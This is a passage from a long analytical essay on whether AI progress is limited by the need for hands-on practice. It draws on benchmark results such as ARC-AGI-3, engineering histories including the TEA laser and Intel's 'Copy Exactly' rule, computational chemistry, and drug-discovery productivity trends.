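| Familiar set of rules | 60.5 | 99.2 | 95.2 |
| New combination of familiar rules | 65.4 | 98.5 | 95.4 |
| Familiar rules never seen together | 63.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 |
| New rule, all pairs of its parts seen together | 56.7 | 79.0 | 90.8 |
| New rule, some parts never seen together | 52.1 | 34.6 | 65.0 |

The first two rows are encouraging because the model trained on only 500 sets of rules and handled new sets almost as well as familiar ones. There are about 231,000 ways to choose two, three or four rules from 49, though many of them leave no valid grid. The same 49 rules form only 1,176 pairs. If a learner needs to see pairs of details together, but not every larger combination, problems with many interacting details require far less practice than the number of combinations suggests.

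In the last row's test, the description made the model do worse than it did with no information. The new rules in that test linked two columns, and the model had never seen a rule that did this. Gangloff and Hůla suggest that the model had come to depend on the description. A model that always receives the rules never has to learn to work them out from the grid, so it can't do that when it fails to understand the description.

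Hiding the description for half of the training puzzles raised the score in the last row from 34.6% to 58.8%, but lowered the score on new combinations of familiar rules by about two points. Adding training puzzles with other column links also helped. Better training methods and more relevant practice both reduced the problem, but neither removed it.

These results come from one tiny model that had read no text, and Gangloff and Hůla did not test language models. Real problems may also involve three-way interactions that can't be found by looking at pairs, as on the coating line where only one combination of all the settings works. The experiment is still useful because Gangloff and Hůla controlled exactly what the model had practised, which nobody outside an AI company can do for a leading language model.

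### Learning an unfamiliar game

Unlike someone solving a puzzle from examples, a new employee has to try things and see what happens. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests this with short video games. A player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, infer its goal and plan (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). People can solve all the games. The foundation designed the scoring to compare how many actions people and AI systems need (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

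Earlier versions of ARC-AGI had already shown that a new format can expose weaknesses. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that in May 2025, o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 3% on its harder successor. The benchmark's designers generally treat scores below 5% as noise.

Language models also did very badly in the preview of ARC-AGI-3, but a much simpler method did better. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that kept a map of the situations it had reached and systematically chose what to try next. The program did no learning, yet it solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels and easily beat agents built on leading language models. This suggests that the language models failed partly because they had trouble keeping track of what they had tried, not just understanding the game.

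The best scores rose quickly after the release. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) report the later scores.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, provider adapter harness | 99.9% |

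A harness is the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its actions. The standard harness is the same for every company's model, so 62.7% is the fair score to compare with earlier ones. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage what information stays available to the model during a long game. Since the model was the same on both, most of its remaining errors on the standard harness probably came from losing track of information, as in Rudakov and colleagues' experiment. Forethought's hopes for in-context learning depend on overcoming the same weakness, and better software overcame it here, at least for games.

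In March, *ARC-AGI-3* attributed the low scores to poor exploration, failure to revise hypotheses and inefficient planning under uncertainty. Scores rose within six months, which showed that these were not lasting limits of language models. The rise is also some evidence against the stall version of the bottleneck hypothesis.

Performance in a game is much weaker evidence about open-ended work. A game responds to each action at once, and a failed attempt has no consequences outside the game. The engineer with the coating line waits a day for each result and pays for the ruined parts. A game's designers also make sure that a person can find everything they need to know within the game. A manager who wants to know why customers are leaving may never find out, and may have to act anyway.

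It is also unclear how much practice the models had on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that earlier versions became vulnerable to overfitting as companies trained their models on material aimed at the benchmark. The foundation tried to prevent this by using games unlike the public ones, but a company can still build many games of its own to train on. GPT-6 Astra's score supports the delay version if the model learned these games quickly without such practice, but it fits the rate version just as well if the model had practised on thousands of similar games.

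### Whether training on some tasks improves others

If reinforcement learning on mathematics and code made models better at everything else, AI companies would not need a separate training environment for every job. The cleanest way to test this is to take two copies of a pretrained model, train one on mathematics, and compare both on unrelated tasks.

The experiment by Mancoridis and colleagues happens to include something close to this. DeepSeek built two of the seven models, V3 and R1, on the same pretrained model. R1 had much more reinforcement learning, largely on problems with answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. The experiment's tests on literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases were mostly very different from that training.

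| Error | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong judgements about examples | 28.5% | 23.5% |
| Faulty new examples | 38% | 39% |
| Faulty edits | 36% | 52% |
| Contradicted its own example | 6.5% | 2% |

R1 contradicted itself less and may have been slightly better at judging examples, but it was no better at writing them and was worse at editing them. The difference in editing is a little more than twice its standard error, so some of it could be chance. The results show no sign of a broad improvement in applying concepts. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because R1's extra training also included written examples to imitate. The models also date from early 2025.

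PotARCin tests transfer between much more similar tasks. Beger and colleagues cite reports that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.6 on data from ARC-AGI-1, and that OpenAI did the same with o3, the predecessor of GPT-5.4. The 400 puzzles they used are public training puzzles, so Claude had probably practised on many of them. Yet its success rate fell by 50 percentage points when it had to use the same rules in five other ways. Unreliability causes part of that fall, so the fall doesn't show that practice failed to transfer. But it should have been smaller if practice had given Claude a firm general grasp of each rule.

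When reinforcement learning does improve performance on unrelated tasks, it may have changed the model's style rather than taught it new skills. Morris and colleagues suspected this was true of the 13 numbers they trained. For example, a model that learns to check its work in mathematics could also start checking its work in law or medicine, without learning anything new about either.

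## Case histories from engineering

Experiments on people and models mostly use small problems prepared in advance. Engineers face whole problems, and histories of their work sometimes record what they already knew, what they were missing and how long they took to find it.

### Testing propellers

By the 1920s, engineers had a theory of how aircraft propellers work. They treated each blade as a row of thin strips, calculated the force on each strip as if it were a small piece of wing, and added up the forces. But the calculation needed four corrections, including one for speed and one for interference. In *Comparison of Model Propeller Tests with Airfoil Theory*, William Durand and E. P. Lesley of Stanford University compared the theory with measurements and called the state of these corrections "far from satisfactory".

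Durand and Lesley tested model propellers in a wind tunnel. They systematically varied the blade's shape, the air speed and the rotation speed, as Just Car Guy's *The Durand Lesley Propeller Collection* (2015) explains. The blog credits Walter Vincenti with bringing this method to historians' attention in his book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*. The first report, in 1917, covered 48 models, and *Experimental Research on Air Propellers, II* added 16 that differed in form, cross-section or pitch. About nine years after the first report, Durand and Lesley (1926) checked the wind-tunnel results against flight tests of five full-size propellers in *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight*.

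General knowledge saved the engineers who tested propellers a lot of effort. They knew which features to vary, and a law of similitude helped them apply results from small models to full-size propellers. They still needed the tests because theory could not reliably predict how well a particular shape would perform.

The tests then produced new general knowledge. *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests* plots the speed of the air behind a propeller against the speed of the blade tips, both relative to the speed of flight. Under flight conditions the plot is a straight line whose slope depends mainly on the effective width of the blade. A later designer could start from that line instead of testing dozens of models again. So in this one domain, the difficulty of applying theory looks more like a one-time delay than a permanent slowdown.

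### The laser that worked only for visitors

Durand and Lesley needed numbers that nobody had measured. In other cases, someone already has a working solution, but other people can't reproduce it.

Early in 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had got beyond about half that pressure. The sociologist Harry Collins visited seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reports that nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one with a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff who moved between them. Two respondents described failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser. Yet the device was not very complicated, and anyone who had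 built the simpler version before could build another in a few days.

In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explains that people missed the need for a short wire between a large capacitor and the top electrode. A long wire has too much inductance, which means it resists rapid changes in current. A circuit diagram shows that the two parts connect, but not how far apart they should be. People working from the diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long. People who had visited a working laboratory had seen a metal frame that held the capacitor near the electrode, so they built one too.

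This knowledge was tacit in a weaker sense than knowing how to ride a bicycle, because anyone who understands the problem can explain it in a sentence. But the people with working lasers often didn't know which details mattered. One told Collins he had four contradictory theories of how his laser worked. A visitor could copy the frame without knowing why it helped.

Sometimes the experts emphasised the wrong detail. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be very precise. Another laboratory found such electrodes impossible to make. Meanwhile, a third had filed its electrodes roughly to shape and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both versions worked. Collins estimates that the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

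Competition was part of the reason the scientists didn't talk. They would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing else, and a member of the Canadian laboratory said that published articles never contained enough for someone else to build the device. In 2021, however, Collins recalled that the journals had contained very good information. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, so it is unclear how much of the trouble came from unwritten know-how and how much from ordinary secrecy.

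He later studied a case that took much longer. Russian physicists had measured how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire crystals, and Collins (2001) reports in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* that nobody else repeated the result for about 20 years. Physicists in Glasgow succeeded only after members of the Glasgow and Moscow teams had visited each other. In one technique, the Russians hung the crystal from a silk thread greased with pig fat. Collins suggests that adding a little more information to experimental reports would make such results easier to repeat.

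A language model trained on every article about the TEA laser would have had the same problem as the British laboratories. Given camera images of a working laser, though, it might copy the frame as the visitors did. The problem would then be missing data, which someone who knew what to photograph could supply with a few photographs.

### Sticky information

Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, calls information like this "sticky". *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (von Hippel, 1994) defines the stickiness of a piece of information as the extra cost of getting it to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use. Tacit knowledge is often sticky, but so is information that its owner charges for or that the recipient lacks the background to understand.

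Information can also be sticky because there is too much of it. Someone copying a device doesn't know which details matter, so to be safe they would need all of them. Von Hippel quotes a scientist who said that the critical detail in copying a gravitational wave detector might be how the original builder glued on the sensors. The builder might forget to mention that the technician always weighs them down with a copy of the journal *Physical Review*.

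Von Hippel cites a study of 26 projects that transferred technology between countries. Passing on and absorbing the know-how cost between 2% and 59% of a project's total budget, and 19% on average. The companies had chosen to attempt the transfer and were cooperating, so the figures leave out cases that looked hopeless from the start. The cost was a considerable burden on the 26 projects but did not stop them.

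The simplest way for companies to deal with sticky information is to do the work where the information is. Breeders of hybrid corn used the same general method across the United States, but they had to run a separate breeding programme for each area because soil, rainfall, pests and growing seasons differed. This case is close to the rate version of the bottleneck hypothesis, although breeders in different areas could work at the same time.

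Another way is to send the problem back and forth. A British supermarket chain asked a Danish bakery for a frozen cake to serve at a kind of social gathering that Danes don't have. The bakery couldn't taste the cake as a British customer would, and the supermarket didn't know how to change the recipe. So the bakery sent samples, the supermarket baked and tasted them, and the bakery adjusted the recipe. The process took five revised versions and three months.

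A company can also pay to make information less sticky, for example by putting it into software. Von Hippel points out that this is most worthwhile for information that many people will need. If a manufacturer's knowledge helps to solve a hundred customers' problems, and each customer's own knowledge helps with only one, the incentive to write down the manufacturer's knowledge is a hundred times as great. The same incentive would lead AI companies to collect knowledge that whole industries share before they collect details specific to one workshop. If so, AI could become useful in every factory long before it could run one without help.

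### Twenty-seven faults in two factory machines

Von Hippel and Tyre (1995), in *How "Learning by Doing" is Done*, provide some evidence on whether most missing details are easy to foresee and engineers are just careless. They studied two new machines that a large computer manufacturer had developed for its own factories. One used a laser to inspect tiny dots of solder paste on circuit boards, and the other was a robot arm that placed computer chips on the dots. The first laser machines had been in use for 18 months and the first robot arms for two years.

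In that time, factory staff had found 27 faults that were serious enough to repair and that engineers had traced to a cause. The designers or users already knew about five of them when the machines arrived. The other 22 were surprises. For each, von Hippel and Tyre worked out where the information was that would have let the designers prevent it.

| The information that would have prevented the fault | Faults |
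|---|---|
| Existed in the factory, but the designers did not know it | 5 |
| Was known to the designers, but they did not use it | 10 |
| Did not exist until people began using the machine | 5 |
| Did not exist until engineers changed another part of production | 2 |

A fault of the first kind involved yellow circuit boards. The robot arm used a camera to find metal patterns on each board. It worked well in the laboratory on sample boards from the factory, which all happened to be green. In the factory, some boards were light yellow, and the camera could not always pick out the patterns. The factory staff knew that the colours varied but did not know that this would matter to the designers.

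The second and largest group is more surprising, because the designers had all the facts but did not see what would follow from them. The designers of the robot arm knew that the factory would put solder paste on the boards before the chips. In the laboratory they used sticky tape instead, because solder would have meant following rules on hazardous materials. But dots of paste are rounded and fairly firm, so when a chip's metal legs came down on the side of a dot, the chip slid sideways.

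In the third and fourth groups, by contrast, nobody could have looked the information up. In one case, operators found they had to adjust the position of chips much more often than anyone had expected, and asked for a convenient way to do it. In another, engineers made a plastic film on the boards slightly thinner to solve an unrelated problem. The inspection machine's laser then passed through the film and reflected off metal inside the board, which made the machine's measurements unreliable.

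Most of the conflicts that already existed when a machine arrived showed up within a month. Finding the cause often took more than one visit, because the failing machine was at the factory and the specialist equipment was at the laboratory. Von Hippel reports that engineers moved between the two about twice per fault on average, and up to seven times. The drive took two to three hours each way. In *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations*, Tyre and von Hippel (1997) make the general point that people can find different clues to the same problem in different places.

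The real factory was a very efficient test because it quickly exposed the conflicts that mattered, whereas the designers would have had to consider a huge number of possible ones. Once a machine had failed on a yellow board, engineers only had to find out why. This supports the claim that practice is hard to replace, but it also suggests that a short period of practice can reveal most of the existing problems. The faults that people create later, by changing how they work, are a better argument that the need for practice lasts.

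### Copying what nobody understands

Intel found a way to transfer a complicated process without first working out which details mattered. Making computer chips takes many steps, and each can affect many others. Intel (1998) explains in its technology journal that during the 1980s, factory performance dropped predictably whenever the company moved a new process from development to mass production. Staff called this the "Intel U", after the shape of the graph.

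Engineers at the receiving factories often changed the equipment or the recipe, hoping to improve them. *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output* (Gasser, 1998) concludes from one generation of chips that such uncontrolled innovation could limit output. Some important details were very obscure. The length of a hose that cooled an electrode once had a catastrophic effect, and outside air pressure could change the results.

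Intel's answer was a rule called "Copy Exactly". In STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024), an Intel leader recalls that when people asked to vote on the idea, he gave himself 22 votes so that he could outvote the 21 participants. Every factory got the same equipment, recipe, paint and tiles, and engineers matched even the diameter of pipes and the number of bends in them. They could depart from the original only if copying was impossible or a change had an overwhelming advantage. If a measurement came out wrong, they had to find the cause instead of adjusting another setting to compensate, because the adjustment might upset something that nobody was measuring.

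This works for the same reason copying a recipe would work on the coating line with 20 settings. Someone who copies every setting from a working combination doesn't need to know which ones interact. Copying everything also makes mistakes easier to find. When one new factory had trouble with the metal lines on its chips, engineers had few differences to investigate, and within a week they traced the problem to a typing error in a recipe.

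Intel says that the drop in performance disappeared and that new factories matched the old ones from the start. This is the company's own account, and there was no similar factory that ignored the rule to compare against. But the improvement was large, and the rule plausibly explains it.

Developers can copy a trained AI model even more exactly than Intel copied its factories, but the copies would work in places that differ from one another. Intel avoided this problem by making the places the same. Other companies could do something similar, such as building identical warehouses, so that a system that had learned one would know them all. In the formula *N* × *T* / *k*, this reduces the number of domains, *N*, instead of the practice time. This approach would not help a plumber who works in old houses. It also helps only after someone has found a process that works, and Intel did not use the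 rule while it was still developing a process.

### When the manual is wrong

Xerox hoped to get similar consistency from its repair technicians by giving them detailed instructions. According to Orr and Crowfoot, the company's official position was that a technician only needed to know how to read and how to use hand tools, since the manual would direct the work. Julian Orr had joined a Xerox research centre in 1979 to provide technical support, and by 1984, according to Works in Progress, he was studying the technicians as an anthropologist.

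SmarterArticles' *AI-Rich, Experience-Poor* (2026) retells one of the cases he recorded. A photocopier kept crashing, but the error codes it displayed did not match the crashes. The manual listed repairs by error code, so it was no help, and the only official option left was to replace the machine. The technician called in a specialist, who was baffled too. The two spent five hours telling each other about other copiers with similar symptoms and testing each idea on the machine. After about a dozen stories, they worked out what was wrong.

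The manual was a good summary of how copiers usually fail, but the men still had to link this machine's odd behaviour to its fault. They did so by combining their memories with new tests. This too was a problem of noticing which knowledge is relevant, which most of Gick and Holyoak's students failed to do. A computer could search thousands of past repairs, but only if someone had recorded them, including the ones where the official codes were wrong.

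Five hours is also much shorter than the months that laboratories spent on the TEA laser. The technicians had spent years learning about copiers in general, but most of that experience carried over to the broken one, so those years don't count as time needed to solve this problem.

### Designs that worked the first time

Some designs need little or no trial and error in the place where people will use them. Von Hippel's best example is the custom computer chip. A customer used to tell a manufacturer what the chip should do, and the manufacturer would design it and build an expensive prototype. The customer usually found faults in the prototype or in their own instructions, and the process started again.

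Manufacturers later found a way to avoid most of this. They made standard chips covered with unconnected components, and gave customers a design program that contained the rules of the manufacturing process. Customers used the program to decide how to connect the components, and worked by trial and error in simulation until the chip did what they wanted. They could do this without learning how to make chips or teaching the manufacturer about their business.

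The program contained enough of the details that matter, so it is a counterexample to the idea that general knowledge always leaves them out. This was possible because manufacturers had spent years learning how their factories behaved, and because a chip's components interact in limited ways that software can represent. Manufacturers then spread the cost of that learning over all their customers.

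Intel also used simulation to plan new factories. Before it moved to larger silicon wafers, it had to decide how many to carry in each batch. Its engineers simulated batches of 13 to 50 wafers. Larger batches were cheaper, but the planned transport equipment could not carry 50, so they chose 25. Intel says that a simulation can take minutes or hours when the physical experiment would take months or years. But its engineers admit that they never examined how some of their assumptions affected the answer.

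Spacecraft are an even harder test, because nobody can go and fix them. In 2012, NASA landed the Curiosity rover on Mars by lowering it on cables from a platform that hovered on rockets. Nobody had used this method before, and NASA could not rehearse the full landing on Earth, where the air is much thicker and gravity is stronger. Engineers tested parts such as the parachute and the radar separately and simulated the rest. The landing worked the first time, though the engineers also had information from earlier Mars missions.

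The same approach can fail. In 2016, the European lander Schiaparelli crashed on Mars after a motion sensor stayed at its maximum reading for about a second, longer than expected. The computer calculated that the lander was below the ground and released the parachute while the lander was still kilometres up. Engineers could reproduce the failure in a simulation afterwards. As with the sticky tape and the solder paste, they had the means to predict the problem but had not tried the right case.

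Boeing designed the 777 airliner on computers in the early 1990s, without the usual full-size mock-up of the whole aircraft. It still flight-tested the aircraft for months before it entered service. Computers have not replaced wind tunnels either. Barlow, Rae and Pope recall in *Low Speed Wind Tunnel Testing* that many experts in the 1970s and early 1980s expected the need for wind tunnel experiments to fade, but the experiments remained central to vehicle design.

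In the successful cases, engineers had good theories of the parts, could test many of them separately, and could spend a lot on looking for trouble. Designers choose how much to spend on that search. Von Hippel and Tyre note that the builders of nuclear power plants worked hard to predict failures, whereas for an ordinary factory machine it may be cheaper to install it and see what goes wrong. Some of the 22 surprises may therefore have been foreseeable with more effort.

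The conditions on Mars also don't change in response to a lander's design. Von Hippel and Tyre make the same point about the first supersonic aircraft, whose designers did not know all the stresses it would face but knew that those stresses would not change during the project. In a factory, people keep changing how they work. We should therefore expect AI to design a reliable machine for a stable environment sooner than one for a busy workplace, even if the first machine is more complicated.

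### Why hard cases are easy to find

Historians and sociologists rarely write about a part that fitted or a manual that was right. Collins says the TEA laser was probably unusually well suited to his argument, because the field was new and the work was experimental. Orr points out that a service technician's job is to deal with technology that has run into trouble. The 27 faults in the factory machines include only those that people noticed after installation and thought worth repairing. Nobody counted the problems that the designers predicted and prevented, so 22 out of 27 is not the rate at which foresight fails.

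The counterexamples have the opposite bias, because people celebrate a successful Mars landing and companies advertise methods that work, while many failed designs never become public. These studies can show that some details are hard to foresee, but a fair estimate of how common such details are would need a random sample of new machines and a record of everything that worked or failed in each one.

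A second difficulty is that some of the delays had human causes. The British laboratories lost months on electrodes because rivals did not talk to each other. The designers of the robot arm did not ask about the colour of the boards. An AI system could ask far more questions and consider far more combinations. If a machine has 200 relevant properties and its factory has another 200, there are 40,000 pairs to check for conflicts. At ten minutes each, checking them would take an engineer more than three years of full-time work, but many copies of a model could do it in a day.

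On the most favourable assumptions, such a system might have prevented 15 of the 22 surprises, because the information for those already existed. It would probably have prevented fewer, because the right warning might have been lost among thousands of false alarms, and someone would have had to test the doubtful ones with real boards and solder. The other seven depended on things that people did later. A system that helped run the whole factory might have caught one or two of these, for example by checking how a thinner film would affect the laser before anyone changed it. But it could not have predicted what operators would want from the machine, which they did not know themselves until they had used it.

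## The record of science: from general theory to working results

The designers of those factory machines lacked facts about the factory. With ordinary matter, physicists have had the general law for a century but often still can't work out what it implies. Erwin Schrödinger published his equation for the behaviour of electrons in 1926. Kohn (1999), in *Nobel Lecture*, recounts a story that Paul Dirac soon declared chemistry finished, since the equation contained all of it, but added that the equation was unfortunately too complicated to solve in almost every case.

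### Calculating from the laws of physics

Describing many electrons together is difficult because they repel one another, so where one is likely to be depends on where all the others are. A full description needs a number for every combination of positions. Suppose a physicist uses a very coarse grid with three points in each direction, or 27 in all. If the electrons did not interact, 100 of them would need 27 numbers each, or 2,700 in total. Because they do interact, the physicist needs 27¹⁰⁰ numbers, or about 10¹⁴³, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

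Kohn, who won a Nobel Prize for a way round this problem, called it the "exponential wall". In 1999 he put the limit for direct solutions at roughly ten atoms and expected better methods to raise it only modestly. Direct solutions work well for very small molecules. A 1933 calculation for the hydrogen molecule, which has two electrons, gave a binding energy of 4.70 electronvolts (eV), compared with a measured value of 4.75 eV.

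Kohn got around this problem with density functional theory (DFT), which he developed in the 1960s with Pierre Hohenberg and Lu Sham. DFT replaces the full description with the electron density, which is the number of electrons per unit volume at each point in space. The density depends on only three coordinates, however many electrons there are, so the computing time grows with roughly the cube of the number of atoms.

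DFT is exact in principle, but it needs a formula that nobody knows, called the exchange-correlation functional. This formula uses the electron density to calculate the part of the energy that comes from the electrons' quantum interactions. The simplest approximation treats the electrons near each point as if they belonged to a uniform gas. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, say that users now choose among hundreds of approximations, often by checking which has worked for similar problems. So even with a complete general theory, chemists need knowledge about particular kinds of material to apply it.

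The approximations often spread electrons out too much. *Localization and delocalization errors in density functional theory* (2007) traces wrong predictions of band gaps to errors of this type. A band gap is a range of energies that electrons in a material can't have. It determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs.

In *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory*, Großmann, Thieme and colleagues (2025) compared calculated band gaps with measured ones. Across 472 materials, a leading density functional theory method was off by 0.53 eV on average, about half of silicon's band gap of about 1.1 eV. The most accurate alternative they tried was off by about 0.3 eV, but they could complete the calculation for only 101 of 171 materials, all with six atoms or fewer in the repeating unit. The rest needed too much memory or computing time.

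The computing time for such methods usually grows with the fourth power of the number of atoms. At that rate, a calculation that takes a minute for ten atoms would take about 190 years for 1,000 atoms. If the time grew with the cube, it would take about two years. But where the best method was practical to run, Großmann and colleagues found it accurate enough to identify doubtful laboratory measurements, so theory can sometimes correct experiment.

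Machine learning has improved the trade-off between computation and accuracy. Luise and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, trained a neural network called Skala to act as the missing functional, using about 400,000 energy differences that they had mostly calculated with methods that need much more computation. Its average error on a broad set of chemistry problems was 2.8 kilocalories per mole, lower than that of leading methods that take more computation to run. The usual target is about 1 kilocalorie per mole. If the error is in the energy barrier that a reaction has to cross, an error of 1 makes the predicted speed at room temperature wrong by a factor of about five, and an error of 2.8 makes it wrong by a factor of about 110.

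Skala kept improving as its developers added data, so this limit may move a long way without new physics. The training data came from calculations, and this simulated practice worked well because an accurate but slow method could supply the answers. But Skala covers a limited part of chemistry and still relies on a separate correction for some weak forces between molecules. *Molecular Implementation of the Machine-Learned Skala Exchange-Correlation Functional in CP2K through GauXC* (2026), which adds Skala to a widely used simulation program, still describes the exchange-correlation functional as DFT's "principal uncontrolled approximation".

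Even a perfect calculation would not fully predict how a real sample behaves, because real samples differ from ideal crystals. The materials scientist Jack Yang explains in *A Practitioner's Guide to Materials Theory and Computation* (2026) that a material's stability depends on its defects and disorder, which depend heavily on how it was made. A chemist who wants to know how a particular sample will behave therefore has to examine it directly.

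In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Stephen Wolfram argues more generally that for some systems, the only way to find out what the rules lead to is to work through every step. He calls this computational irreducibility. He trained a small neural network on 32 million examples of a grid in which a simple rule produces each row of cells from the one before. The network predicted the simple patterns but got the complicated ones only roughly right.

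One small network might have missed a shortcut that a better one would find. Wolfram also accepts that every irreducible system contains "pockets" where shortcuts exist. Even if he is right that AI can't solve all of science, progress could still be very fast, because engineers can often choose to build things whose behaviour they can predict.

### How much can a strong reasoner learn from little data?

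Physicists can at least look up Schrödinger's equation. A related dispute concerns how much an AI system could work out without being told the underlying laws, as might happen in a workplace that nobody has described.

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message*, the stars start to flicker in code, sending one bit per second to an unusually clever human race. After about six weeks, the four million bits received form a picture. People have ten years to study it before the next one arrives, and by the third picture they have worked out much of the physics of the senders' universe. Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of superintelligent AI, concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple.

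Counting bits, as with the coating line, gives this some support. Picking out a theory that takes 1,000 bits to write down requires about 1,000 bits of relevant information, and three webcam frames contain millions of bits.

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, replies that hardly any of those bits are relevant. Newton's law says that all masses attract each other, but in a video two falling apples simply move down side by side. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, their attraction would move each of them about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal gives an even smaller distance, apparently because of a slip in the arithmetic.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. The video fits many other explanations too, such as a floor that pulls on everything equally or a room inside an accelerating spaceship. Most of these are simpler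 than an enormous planet that the camera can't see.

Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two objects in a laboratory, but he needed 160-kilogram balls, a very sensitive balance and a cage to keep out the wind. titotal argues more generally that an observation has to isolate the variable someone wants to know about. More frames of the same apple soon add almost nothing. titotal also reveals that the essay's pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, made by software that included neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's, so nobody could have correctly deduced from them that either law was at work.

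Yudkowsky and titotal are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky says only that the superintelligence would consider relativity, perhaps not as its favourite theory, while titotal mostly argues that it couldn't know relativity was true. Knowing which theory is true matters more for practical work, because an engineer with ten possible explanations for a failed part has to know which one to act on.

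Yudkowsky's own story illustrates this. After years of work on the first picture, the best minds on Earth still have two theories. The first 128 bits of the second picture, two minutes of data, settle the question because they fit one theory and look nothing like what the other predicted.

titotal, for his part, agrees that an AI could find the laws of physics much faster than people did if it had the same experiments. Better reasoning can therefore reduce the number of experiments a problem needs, as it does on the coating line, but can't always reduce it to zero. An AI system could also choose its experiments. A webcam that someone else has pointed at an apple is an unusually poor source of information about gravity.

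### Better tools and fewer drugs

Drug companies have plenty of data, but their experience is one of the best arguments for the bottleneck hypothesis. Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, found that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, a total fall of about 80-fold. Over the same period, biologists discovered the structure of DNA and read the human genome, and chemists learned to make and test molecules far faster. Scannell and colleagues call the trend Eroom's law, reversing the spelling of "Moore" in Moore's law, which describes the steady improvement of computer chips.

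One explanation is that the tools let researchers test more molecules without making the tests better at predicting what would work in patients. Researchers first test a molecule on cells or animals, and the results may be a poor guide to its effects in people. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, calculate that a change of 0.1 in the correlation between the results of such a test and the results in patients can matter as much as testing ten or even 100 times as many molecules.

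A simplified example shows why. Suppose a company tests 1,000 molecules and picks the one with the best score. Suppose also that the scores and the true benefits to patients both follow bell curves, with each measured in standard deviations above the average molecule. The best score will be about 3.24 on average. If the correlation between scores and benefits is 0.5, the chosen molecule's expected benefit is half of that, or 1.62. The table gives the expected benefit for other cases.

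| Molecules tested | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.30 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 1.54 | 1.93 | 2.31 |
| 100,000 | 1.75 | 2.19 | 2.63 |

Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 helps about as much as testing ten times as many molecules. A company that switches to a model with a correlation of 0.4 and tests ten times as many molecules ends up with a slightly worse drug than before. Drug discovery could therefore become less productive even as the tools got faster.

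Scannell and Bosley also suggest why the models might have become worse on average. A bacterium in a dish is much like the same bacterium in a patient, so researchers soon found good antibiotics. Once a disease has good treatments, companies lose interest in it and in the model that worked. They are left with diseases like Alzheimer's, for which the models are poor. Stroke is another example. O'Collins and colleagues counted 1,026 candidate treatments in the scientific literature (*1,026 Experimental Treatments in Acute Stroke*, 2006), but doctors at the time had only one widely accepted drug for dissolving the clot.

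This explanation is hard to test, because companies give very few molecules to patients and so can't measure the correlation directly. Scannell and colleagues offered other explanations in a 2012 paper. New drugs have to be better than old ones that are now cheap and often very good. Regulators have become more cautious after each safety scandal. Companies may also have hired too many people and spent too much, or relied too heavily on screening huge numbers of molecules against a single target. Only the explanation about screening is close to the bottleneck hypothesis.

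The trend also stopped. In *Breaking Eroom's Law*, Ringel, Scannell and colleagues (2020) found that new drugs per dollar had risen since about 2010, which they partly credit to better information about the causes of disease. In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel and colleagues (2024) found that a drug was 2.6 times as likely to get from its first trial to approval if human genetics supported its target. Genetics is general knowledge that took decades to produce practical results, which seems to fit the delay version of the hypothesis better than the stall version.

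### What AI has changed in biology

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Measuring one protein's shape in the laboratory could take a biologist months or years, and biologists tried for 50 years to predict the shape from the chain. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted shapes accurately enough to match laboratory measurements for many proteins. By 2022, DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

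AlphaFold is also good evidence against pessimism based on the difficulty of first-principles calculation. Simulating every atom of a folding protein takes a huge amount of computation, but AlphaFold avoids this by learning from some 170,000 structures that biologists had measured and put in a public database since the 1970s. Few other sciences have a collection like this. AlphaFold also compares each protein with its evolutionary relatives, so it may be less reliable for artificial proteins that have none.

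Shirley Ho (2026), in *Building an AI Polymath*, calls models like AlphaFold deep but isolated, and says general models can't yet reason about physical phenomena from first principles. But she also reports early evidence of transfer in fluid dynamics, where training a model first on data from biology or oceanography made it better at problems in aerodynamics and astrophysics. These fields share the same underlying equations, so this is closer to near transfer than far transfer.

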